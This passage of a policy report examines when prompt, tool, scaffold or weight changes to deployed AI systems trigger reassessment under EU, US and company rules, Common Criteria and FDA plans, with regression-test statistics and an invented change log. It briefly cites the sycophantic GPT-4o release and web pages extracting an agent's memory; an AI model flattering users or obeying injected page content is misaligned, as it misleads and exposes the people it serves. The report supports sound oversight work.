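- One of the conditions that the developer named in advance as invalidating its justification has come about.
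- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, access to additional tools or more inference compute.
- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments materially undermine the tests' relevance to real use, materially improve testing methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

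The code explicitly counts a new tool and a larger computing budget as possible triggers, even if the weights are unchanged. It doesn't mention system prompt edits here, but an edit that materially changed the model's tendencies would qualify. A new scaffold could also qualify if it raised capability or changed how the model fits into a system.

The last ground can apply even when nobody has changed the product. If someone publishes a scaffold that makes similar models far more capable, the developer has reason to think its own tests were too weak. The ground about incidents can also apply when the incident happened at another company. Anthropic's search of its own records after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 is the sort of check this ground should prompt.

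Whether a change counts depends largely on the word "materially", which the code doesn't define. Few assessors would call GLM-5.3's difference of under a point between scaffolds material. If the ARC-AGI-3 games had measured a dangerous skill, GPT-6 Astra's 80-point gain would clearly have been material. Most changes fall between these two, and the developer is the first to judge whether they are material.

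The deadline depends on who caused the change. A developer that deliberately changes a model it sells must finish the full assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. If it only later discovers grounds for an update, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete this work. Once it has confirmed an update, it normally has five business days to give the AI Office access to the updated report.

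There is also a calendar rule. A developer must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will put a more capable model on the market within a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk that the developer has identified.

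The exception for unchanged models is awkward because a developer that hasn't changed its model may believe the model's capabilities are the same, even though other people's scaffolds have increased what anyone can do with it. The ground about new developments should still apply in that case, but only if the developer notices those developments.

### Models that are similarly safe or safer

The code lets a developer skip some work by comparing a model with a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions. First, it must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. Second, the developer must know enough about its design, capabilities and protections. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

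The new model then has to pass a comparison for each risk:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible error or a minor gain that brings no material increase in risk.
3. No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and nothing else suggests that the risk is materially higher.

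A model that passes for every risk is exempt from the six-monthly update, and its developer doesn't need outside evaluators for it. The main rule still applies, so a new tool that materially undermines the justification requires a full assessment.

The comparison applies to individual versions of a model, and the code's glossary allows versions of the same model to have different tools or safeguards. A developer could therefore compare configurations, such as a chatbot with and without a web browser. The two might score equally on questions that need no browser, but the browser would still be a known difference in affordances, and the developer would have to explain why it doesn't materially raise the risk.

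Benchmarks could also understate the new version's capability if it were tested with a poor scaffold. The code guards against this by requiring the developer to run them under its general rules for model evaluation, which include up-to-date elicitation. Its treatment of older models is weaker. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full process, so a new model may be exempted even though its reference was never assessed to the code's standard. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

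### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, and the strictest ones cover high-risk systems. These are systems that are built into products covered by EU safety law or that can significantly affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that screens job applicants. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the postponed deadlines as 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product law.

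Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before putting the system on the market. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in that assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

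Under this definition, a change to a prompt, tool or scaffold can be substantial even if the weights stay the same, provided it is unplanned and affects compliance. Planned changes of any size are exempt. The provider is therefore in much the same position as an assessor who defines a set of permitted configurations. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that providers can make a strategic choice to define their first assessment broadly, which means more work at the start but less reassessment for others later.

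CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then also uses it to judge employees for promotion, gives it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are likely to be substantial if the first assessment didn't anticipate them.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, or retrain it regularly on the latest year of applications. It might use the vendor's settings page to change the weight of each criterion and lower the shortlist cut-off, which can alter who gets an interview without any change to the code or training data. The vendor might also replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. CERRE doesn't settle these cases, and in June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing its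 guidelines on substantial modification.

CERRE's hospital example shows how a system can effectively change without anyone modifying it. One program estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses the estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first program's vendor recalibrates it on newer patients, following a plan approved in advance, so the change probably isn't substantial. But the other two programs now receive scores with a different meaning and may be running outside the range in which their vendors validated them. Their weights, prompts and code haven't changed, so the definition may miss the change in their environment when it is applied to one system at a time.

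### When an operator becomes the provider

A company that builds on someone else's system can take over the provider's duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, this happens in three situations:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

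The rule about purpose can apply to a change made entirely with prompts and ordinary code. In another of CERRE's examples, a company sends a job description and a batch of CVs over a network to a general-purpose system, with a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the system a new purpose, even though it hasn't changed any weights. A far more powerful scaffold for an ordinary task would not have the same legal effect.

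If the same company merely gives all its employees a general assistant, the position is less clear. Somebody in the personnel department might use it to summarise CVs, and somebody else might ask it to compare the candidates systematically. If every such use counted, many ordinary customers would become providers, which CERRE considers contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. But if none counted, a company could use an informal prompt for a task that would otherwise require an assessed product.

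General-purpose systems also lack a baseline to compare a modification with, because nobody has carried out a conformity assessment for one particular purpose. CERRE finds the rule especially hard to apply once a provider adds tools and planning, because the agent may then start contributing to a high-risk activity, such as recruitment, that no operator chose for it.

When an operator takes over as provider of a system, the original provider no longer has that role for the system but must help the operator. Under the July 2026 amendments, this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This would give the operator much of what it needs for an impact analysis. However, the original provider doesn't have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk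 one. One sentence in a developer's terms of use can therefore leave an operator who ignores it with the provider's duties but without this information.

Suppliers of models and tools for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access they will give. Public tools under an open-source licence are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. A provider that connects its agent to free tools from a public registry may therefore have no agreement with the people who can change them.

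### The compute test for modified models

A company can also become the provider of a general-purpose *model* by modifying someone else's. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original.

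If a model was trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for modifying it is 2 × 10²⁵. A modifier that can't be expected to know the training figure, and can't estimate it, uses a third of the Act's general threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the category for the most advanced models, that is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In this example, the threshold is six times lower for a modifier that doesn't know the training figure.

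A new prompt, tool or scaffold uses no training compute, so by this indicator it never counts as a change. Most further training doesn't count either, including the effective kinds that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, which use little compute. An operator could get a very large gain in capability and stay far below the threshold.

The Commission chose a compute threshold because companies can estimate compute fairly easily, and set it high because a low one would turn many small firms into regulated providers. It accepts that few modifications currently meet the test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. The guidelines aren't binding and the compute figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a smaller modification had significantly changed a model's capabilities. An operator who relied on the figure alone would have little warning of this.

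*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study published by the EU, discusses two ways to decide whether a modified model counts as new. A regulator could measure how far the model's capabilities or individual answers differ from the original's, or it could rely on proxies such as the computation and data used to modify it. Only direct measurement could be extended to detect the effect of a scaffold. It would cost more than using proxies, and the regulator would have to choose the tests and allow for variation between runs of an unchanged system.

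By contrast, the guidelines treat everything the original developer does to a model after the first large training run as part of the same model's life, along with the model's release and use. Under this reading, the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 would count as the same model as its predecessor. The developer would still have to reassess systemic risk, because that duty is continuous and doesn't depend on whether a new model exists.

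### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk if its annual revenue is above $500 million.

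SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report, but it doesn't define a substantial modification. A developer could count a major new tool, or count only new weights. Readers can at least see which it chose and compare that with other companies' rules. The duty applies to whoever trained the frontier model, so an operator that only builds a scaffold around one doesn't have to report anything.

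New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have two numerical triggers for a comprehensive assessment. One was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The other was six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic measured that progress in calendar time because it had no way to estimate how much the methods had improved.

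The six-month trigger was unusual because it could apply even when nobody had changed the weights. It worked like the expiry date in a capability margin, but with a fixed period instead of a measured growth rate. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced the triggers with Risk Reports every three to six months and a roadmap of planned safety work. These reports should also cover new scaffolds and tools, but their value depends on whether Anthropic runs new capability tests for each report or reuses old results.

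Google DeepMind revised its framework in a similar way. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version calls for a risk assessment when a new frontier model is first released, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Adding a tool could have either effect, but it is unclear whether old weights with a new tool count as a "version".

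OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more explicit about the deployed system. Its April 2025 version covers agentic systems that substantially raise the frontier of capability. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply as a result. The condition about earlier reports is close to an impact analysis, because it depends on whether old evidence still fits the new configuration.

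In July 2025, OpenAI gave one such product, ChatGPT agent, its own assessment. The agent could browse the web, run commands in a terminal and connect to a user's other applications. In its system card, which reports a release's safety tests, OpenAI treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as precautionary. It also launched the agent without ChatGPT's memory feature, to make it harder for malicious web pages to extract what the system remembered about a user.

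The card shows that a company can assess a product together with its tools, but it is a limited precedent for reassessing old weights. OpenAI had trained a model to use these tools, so the weights were new as well. The card doesn't establish that OpenAI would have done the same assessment for an existing model with a terminal attached.

### Changes the developer can't see

Suppose an operator has been using a model to answer customers' questions, then builds a scaffold that lets it run for hours, remember earlier attempts and use a command line. The developer's duties under the code of practice could apply, because the glossary counts use by other parties as use of the model, and a material change in use is a reason to reassess the model. But they apply only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe the change has happened.

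Several of the code's requirements depend on what the developer knows. Developers have to test models with scaffolds and tools like those in planned products, and like those already used with similar models, if they know about them. They have to document how software components and the model fit together in AI systems "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of this. The operator knows about its new scaffold but hasn't signed the code. It has used no training compute, and unless it has entered a high-risk field, the AI Act's rules on modification probably don't apply to it either. The operator may therefore have no duty to assess a change that greatly raises capability, and the developer may not know enough for its own duty to apply.

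The code requires appropriate monitoring after release, so these limits do not excuse a developer from looking at how its model is used. It suggests methods such as analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, collecting user feedback, and watching software repositories and public forums. A developer that hosts its model also receives the system prompt and tool descriptions with each request. A developer can learn a good deal about popular public scaffolds from these sources, but much less about a private one, whose code stays on the operator's computers, and almost nothing about a model that people have downloaded.

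A contract could close part of the gap. The developer could list the kinds of change its assessment doesn't cover, such as code execution or unattended runs longer than an hour, and require operators to report them in advance. Operators may be reluctant to reveal product plans to a company that also competes with them, and a developer with thousands of customers couldn't investigate every notice. Even so, operators would know when their configuration was outside the assessment, which none of the texts below guarantees for ordinary products.

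| Text | Assessed item | Trigger | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Measure 1.2 | The model, in all versions relevant to the risk | Trigger points chosen by the developer, for lighter tests | Developer |
| EU code, Measure 7.6 | The same | Reasonable grounds to think the justification materially undermined, including by new tools, more inference compute or new uses; six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Developer |
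| AI Act, Articles 3(23) and 43(4) | A high-risk system with a stated purpose | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Provider, or whoever makes the change and becomes the provider |
| AI Act, Article 25(1)(c) | A system that was not high-risk | A new purpose that makes it high-risk | The party that changes the purpose |
| Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | A model modified by another company | A significant change, indicated by more than a third of the original training compute | The company that modifies it |
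| California, SB 53 | A frontier model | A new or "substantially modified" version; large developers explain how they decide | Developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | A frontier model | Close to California's approach | Developer |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | The company's models | A report every three to six months | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Frontier models and agentic systems | Among others, a deployment change that makes earlier reports no longer apply | OpenAI |
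| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | A frontier model and its later versions | First release, then meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance | Google DeepMind |

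## How can minor changes be told from major ones?

Most laws and company policies require a reassessment after a "material" or "substantial" change but leave the developer to decide which changes qualify. Operators who often edit prompts and add tools need a more practical way to sort changes. They could consider which part changed, what new access or powers the system gained, how much its measured behaviour changed, or how long it has been since the last assessment.

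### Four kinds of trigger

Under a trigger based on parts, the operator lists the parts whose replacement calls for a reassessment, such as the weights, the tools and the safeguards, and may change everything else freely. Software can apply this rule with little effort by comparing checksums. However, the trigger depends only on which part changed, not on what the change does. A scaffold release that only tidies the log files would send the whole system back for testing. If the operator leaves the prompt off the list to avoid constant alarms, nobody reviews an edit that deletes the prompt's ban on clearing machines.

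With a trigger based on access, the operator compares what the system can reach and do before and after the change, including the files it can read, the accounts it can alter, the money it can spend and the time it can run before a person looks at its work. This requires an inventory of permissions, which is mostly paperwork but becomes harder to keep once the agent can write its own programs. The rule would flag harmless changes, such as read access to a canteen menu. It would also miss the scaffold that raised GPT-6 Astra's game score at low effort by 80 points, because that scaffold kept the model's earlier reasoning, which gave it no new access.

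A more direct method is for the operator to test the old and new versions and reassess the system if the results differ by more than a set amount. This takes the most work, and it covers only the behaviour someone thought to test. OpenAI's launch tests of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o looked good because none measured sycophancy. Chance differences between runs can also make a harmless edit look harmful.

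Reassessing on a fixed schedule requires no judgement about which changes are major. An operator who reassesses every six months can budget for it, and will eventually catch changes that nobody recorded, such as a supplier's silent update to a tool. The expiry date on a capability estimate works the same way. But a dangerous change made the day after an assessment could be in use for almost six months before the next one, and a system that hasn't changed goes through the same expensive tests again.

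### How Common Criteria sorts changes

Common Criteria, the certification scheme for products such as firewalls and smart cards, has a procedure called assurance continuity for products that change after certification. The scheme's development board describes it in CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021). In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer changes the certified product, for instance with a patch or a new feature.
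2. The developer works out which evidence the change affects, updates it, reruns its regression tests and writes an impact analysis report.
3. The certification body reads the report and decides whether the change is minor or major.
4. For a minor change, the body adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing and publishes a short report. If the developer has also changed its development environment, a laboratory may first have to check the affected measures.
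5. For a major change, an independent laboratory evaluates the product again and reuses old results that still apply. The body issues a new certificate, and the new version becomes the baseline for later changes.

A change is minor if the independent evaluators wouldn't need to repeat their work, and major if they would. This depends on how the change affects assurance, meaning the grounds for confidence in the product, and not on how much of the product changed. CCDB points out that a change to many parts may leave assurance intact, while a change to one small part may have far-reaching effects on it.

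The scheme provides examples but no fixed method for telling minor changes from major ones, because nobody can predict every possible change to every product. New hardware underneath a certified program is probably a minor change if the interface between them stays the same, and probably a major one if the interface changes. Adding or removing a security requirement is major, while a bug fix could be either.

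Judging changes by the evidence they affect has a weakness. The less the evaluators examined at the start, the more the developer can change later without calling them back. In one of the examples, a change to the source code counts as minor at the scheme's lowest level of scrutiny because it doesn't affect the assurance documents. An AI developer whose original assessment made few claims could likewise report that most changes didn't affect its evidence.

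Under the procedure, several minor changes can also add up to a major one. IPA, the agency that runs the scheme in Japan, tells developers to check the total change since the first certified version as well as the latest change. Without that check, a developer could turn a product into something quite different through a series of edits that each looked minor.

Under the 2021 rules, developers could generally add minor changes for up to two years after certification. CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), a Japanese translation of a later version of the rules, extends this period until the certificate expires. Approval of a minor change doesn't postpone the expiry date, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*.

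The scheme also has a procedure, called re-assessment, for a product that hasn't changed while attackers have improved. A laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis with current attack methods. If the product passes and its owner publishes the report, the certificate lasts longer. If it fails and the owner doesn't publish the report, the certificate moves to the archive. The closest equivalent for AI would be retesting old weights with the newest scaffolds.

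A new tool for an AI agent would usually be a major change under these rules, because it adds a function that the original claims don't cover. A prompt edit is harder to classify. In step 2, the developer goes through a checklist that includes whether the change affects the design, the user guidance, the tests or the vulnerability analysis. Any sentence in a prompt may influence anything the model writes, so a strict developer would tick most of the list for every edit, but a lenient one would call the same edit a clarification.

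Developers also avoid the procedure when it costs too much. According to jtsec, a Spanish security laboratory, they often ship patched products but mostly don't re-certify them. Their customers must then choose between a certified version with known faults and a repaired version without a certificate. An operator who edits a prompt every week would have even more reason to skip the procedure.

Impact analysis also takes a lot of manual work in ordinary safety engineering. *Survey on Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis in Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2014) covers 97 practitioners in 28 countries, who had automated little of the work and complained most often about poor tool support. Safety standards offer only general guidance on how to analyse a change, and some don't clearly state when to do it. The survey is old, but AI operators probably won't find a ready-made method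 in the standards for telling minor changes from major ones.

### Approving changes in advance

An assessor can avoid sorting every change as it arrives by approving some of them beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allows this through predetermined change control plans. Without a plan, a manufacturer generally needs fresh authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the process for devices that use AI:

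1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it plans to make and the performance the device must reach after each one.
2. It writes a protocol for each change. This covers the data, any retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.
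4. FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
5. Later, the manufacturer makes a listed change, follows the protocol and records the result. It doesn't need a new authorisation.

A significant change that isn't on the list, or that fails its tests, will probably need a new submission. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be selling its device illegally. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version, recommends the same three documents.

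FDA recommends that a manufacturer's change plan contain a small number of specific, testable changes, and every change must keep the device within its intended use. One of its hypothetical examples is software that helps primary care providers assess skin lesions from photographs. The plan allows the manufacturer to add phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification, as long as the software performs as well as before. It doesn't cover a thermal camera or a version for patients to use by themselves.

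The camera specification shows how a plan can cover products that nobody has named yet. A factory could do the same for its maintenance agent by listing "replace a manual with the manufacturer's newer edition" as an approved change. The protocol would require a set of test questions, a limit on wrong answers, and a way to restore the old manual. Adding a tool that only looks up part numbers could also qualify as an approved change, because the tool's inputs and outputs have a fixed form, but adding code execution could not, because nobody can specify in advance what the agent will do with it.

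For prompts, a plan could list "changes to the length and layout of answers". But a prompt has no measurable property like a camera's resolution, so the approval would have to rely almost entirely on the tests run after each edit.

Those tests become less reliable if an operator repeatedly uses the same questions to choose edits. FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this. An operator who edits prompts weekly would need a steady supply of new questions.

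Another FDA example concerns software that sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The approved plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies. After one round of retraining, the manufacturer notices that the software can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but needs a new authorisation because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

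That manufacturer had a commercial reason to report the new ability. A developer whose new scaffold makes an agent better at breaking into computers won't want to publicize the change, and may not notice it. A change plan for a general-purpose model would therefore have to include tests for abilities that nobody intended to add.

ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a proposed extension to Common Criteria, sets requirements for patch management. Evaluators examine the initial product and the manufacturer's development processes, but don't test the patched version. This suits a company that changes its product often, but customers then depend on the company's own tests, which is risky if those tests can't detect the failures that matter.

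### How many runs a regression test needs

If a new version completes 300 independent runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. It could still be worse than the old version, whose failure rate may have been 0.1%.

Comparing versions takes many more runs. Let *p*₁ be the old failure rate and *p*₂ the new one. The operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂. The usual approximation for the number of runs per version is:

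*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the sum is:

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,140 runs per version

With only 300 runs per version, the operator would miss a doubling from 2% to 4% about 70% of the time. An operator who cares only about increases can use a one-sided test, which needs about 900 runs per version. About 135 runs per version are enough to detect a larger rise, from 2% to 10%.

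The number of runs grows quickly as failures become rarer. The costs below again assume $4.66 per run.

| Rise in the failure rate | Runs per version | Cost for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | $11,000 |
| 0.2% to 0.4% | 11,700 | $109,000 |
| 0.02% to 0.04% | 118,000 | $1.1 million |

A failure that happens once in 5,000 runs may still be unacceptable if it injures someone. No operator will spend a million dollars to check whether one prompt edit doubled that rate, so ordinary regression tests can't protect against rare, severe failures. The operator can look for more frequent warning signs, such as forbidden tool calls that the access limits blocked. Tests with difficult or hostile inputs may also produce more failures per run. Neither method directly measures how often the severe failure occurs in normal use.

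It is safer to set a margin, as in FDA's alarm example, and call a change minor only if there is evidence that the new version isn't worse by more than that margin. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small test will usually find none. If both versions have a true failure rate of 2%, it takes about 600 runs per version to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate hasn't risen by more than 2 points. A margin of 1 point requires about 2,400.

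Checking many behaviours at once produces false alarms. If an operator tests 20 independent behaviours and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, a harmless edit has a 64% chance of triggering at least one. The operator can use a stricter threshold for each test, but then needs more runs to keep the same chance of detecting real harm.

Tests can also miss harmful changes that are small individually but add up. Suppose each of ten prompt edits raises the failure rate by 0.2 points, from 2% to 4% in total. If the operator compares each version only with the previous one, a test with 1,140 runs per version will flag any single edit as worse only about 5% of the time. The same test has an 80% chance of detecting the total increase if the operator compares the version with all ten edits to the original. This is a good statistical reason to follow IPA's advice to keep the first certified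 version for comparison.

### Continuous assurance

All these methods apply only when a change occurs or a set date arrives. Under continuous assurance, the operator keeps checking, while the system is in use, whether the safety argument still holds.

One proposal is a dynamic safety case. A safety case breaks a conclusion into claims, each supported by evidence. In a dynamic one, the developer also links the claims to measurements and configuration records that update as the system runs. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't carry out a certain kind of attack, and supports this with tests on the best available scaffolds. If someone publishes a better scaffold, software can mark the claim as open again and notify the person responsible for it.

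This makes impact analysis somewhat easier for AI, because the developer only has to know which claims depend on the part that changed, not trace the change through the weights. But someone must have identified those dependencies beforehand. A safety case without a claim about sycophancy would have given no warning when OpenAI's new training signals made GPT-4o more flattering. Keeping safety cases up to date is also a problem in existing practice. De la Vara and colleagues concluded from their survey that companies should probably manage changes to their safety cases better.

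Another approach is to measure how far a system has moved from its approved state. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose this for autonomous robots. Certification defines a region *B* of acceptable states, which includes the environment in which the assessors tested the robot. If *S*(*t*) is the robot's observed state at time *t*, its compliance depends on:

Δ(*t*) = the shortest distance from *S*(*t*) to any point in *B*

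The distance is zero inside the region and grows as the system moves away from it. If the region for one measurement runs from 0% to 3% wrong answers, a system with 1% is at distance zero and a system with 5% is 2 percentage points outside. The operator may tolerate a small distance but has to act if it exceeds an agreed margin.

Eide and Holt admit that nobody can observe Δ(*t*) as a single number. An operator has indirect measurements of the model's behaviour, its cognitive skills, its performance at work, and the environment, and these have no common unit. If the factory's agent starts using 12 model calls per request against an approved limit of 10, and its wrong answers rise from 3% to 4%, there is no natural way to add the two extra calls to the one percentage point. Somebody has to choose how much each counts, and that choice can decide whether the system passes.

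For this reason, only some of their triggers depend on a total score. A collision or a breach of a force limit immediately starts a safe shutdown. An extreme result on a single measure narrows what the robot may do and leads to a new evaluation, even if its other results are normal. When several subsystems quickly get worse together, the operator restricts the robot in stages and may eventually withdraw its authorisation. A weighted score of all the measurements leads only to responses that take little effort, such as closer monitoring.

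Changes in the environment need a different response. Suppose the factory buys machines that its manuals don't cover. The old certification no longer describes the place where the agent works, even though the agent hasn't become worse. Eide and Holt would then have assessors either recertify the system under the new conditions or revise the description of where it may operate.

They are also cautious about results that are better than expected. A robot that beats its certified scores may have improved, or it may be getting easier tasks or exploiting a flaw in the measurement. Evidence of decline can therefore reduce its permissions automatically, but only a person can expand them. This caution applies even more to general-purpose models, because a higher score on a dangerous skill is itself a reason for concern.

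The preprint contains no experiments, simulations or validated thresholds, and Eide and Holt call the lack of testing its most important gap. A further difficulty with AI agents is that monitoring detects a change only after it has affected the system's behaviour, whereas impact analysis under IEC 61508 comes before the change. Monitoring would show no difference in an agent that had been given code execution but hadn't used it yet. For systems with retrieval, Eide and Holt recommend comparing changes with limits approved in advance, much as in FDA's plans, because a fixed version number is of little use when the documents keep changing.

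### A worked change log

Suppose the factory completes a full assessment of its maintenance agent on 4 January and makes five changes over the next few months. It tries out four rules side by side:

- **Part:** reassess after any change to the weights, prompt, tools, scaffold or safeguards. The document index and the inference settings are exempt because they change so often.
- **Access or powers:** reassess if the agent can reach, alter or do more than before, or can run for longer without a person checking it.
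- **Measured effect:** test each change separately against the January version, with 1,140 ordinary maintenance questions, and reassess if the share of wrong answers rises significantly. The January version got 23 wrong, or 2.0%.
- **Elapsed time:** reassess every six months.

The results are invented.

| Date | Change | Part | Access or powers | Measured effect | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
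| 12 January | Prompt: "manaul" corrected to "manual" | Reassess | No | No (25 wrong) | No |
| 3 February | New retrieval index for the same manuals | No | No | Reassess (50 wrong) | No |
| 2 March | Code execution, for calculating service intervals | Reassess | Reassess | No (21 wrong) | No |
| 20 April | Limit raised from 10 to 200 model calls per request | No | Reassess | No (24 wrong) | No |
| 11 May | Input classifier removed after false alarms | Reassess | No | No (23 wrong) | No |

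Only the rule about parts flags the typo. An edit logged as "typo fixed" can still cause harm, so flagging it isn't necessarily wasted effort. For example, correcting "the machine may now run" to "the machine may not run" changes only one letter but reverses the meaning.

The new index is dangerous because it splits long tables, which can separate a stopping time from the name of its machine. The agent has no new access, and the factory exempted the index from its list of parts, so only the test finds the problem.

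Adding code execution requires a reassessment under both the rules about parts and the rules about access, but the agent gave slightly fewer wrong answers on the test than before. The test questions are about maintenance and give the agent no reason to run a harmful program. An operator who trusted the score would conclude that code execution, the most powerful new tool in the log, had made the agent safer.

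Only the access rule flags the longer run, and only because the factory chose to count running time as a power. If it had counted just files and accounts, none of the rules would have caught the longer run before July. A check against the ranges permitted in the January assessment would also have worked, because that assessment limited the agent to ten model calls.

Removing the classifier doesn't change the agent's tools or accounts, and the ordinary test questions never triggered the classifier. The measured result would probably have been different if the factory had included attempts at misuse in the test. Without them, the only warning is in the list of parts.

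The six-month rule has no effect until 4 July, when it requires a full reassessment whether or not anything has changed. By then, the agent will have had code execution for four months.

A problem with testing each change separately is also easy to miss in the log. Since 11 May, the factory has been running an agent that can execute code and take up to 200 steps, on requests that no input classifier has screened. The factory has never tested these three changes together. It tested code execution with the old step limit and the classifier in place, the longer limit without code execution, and the removal of the classifier without either of the other changes.
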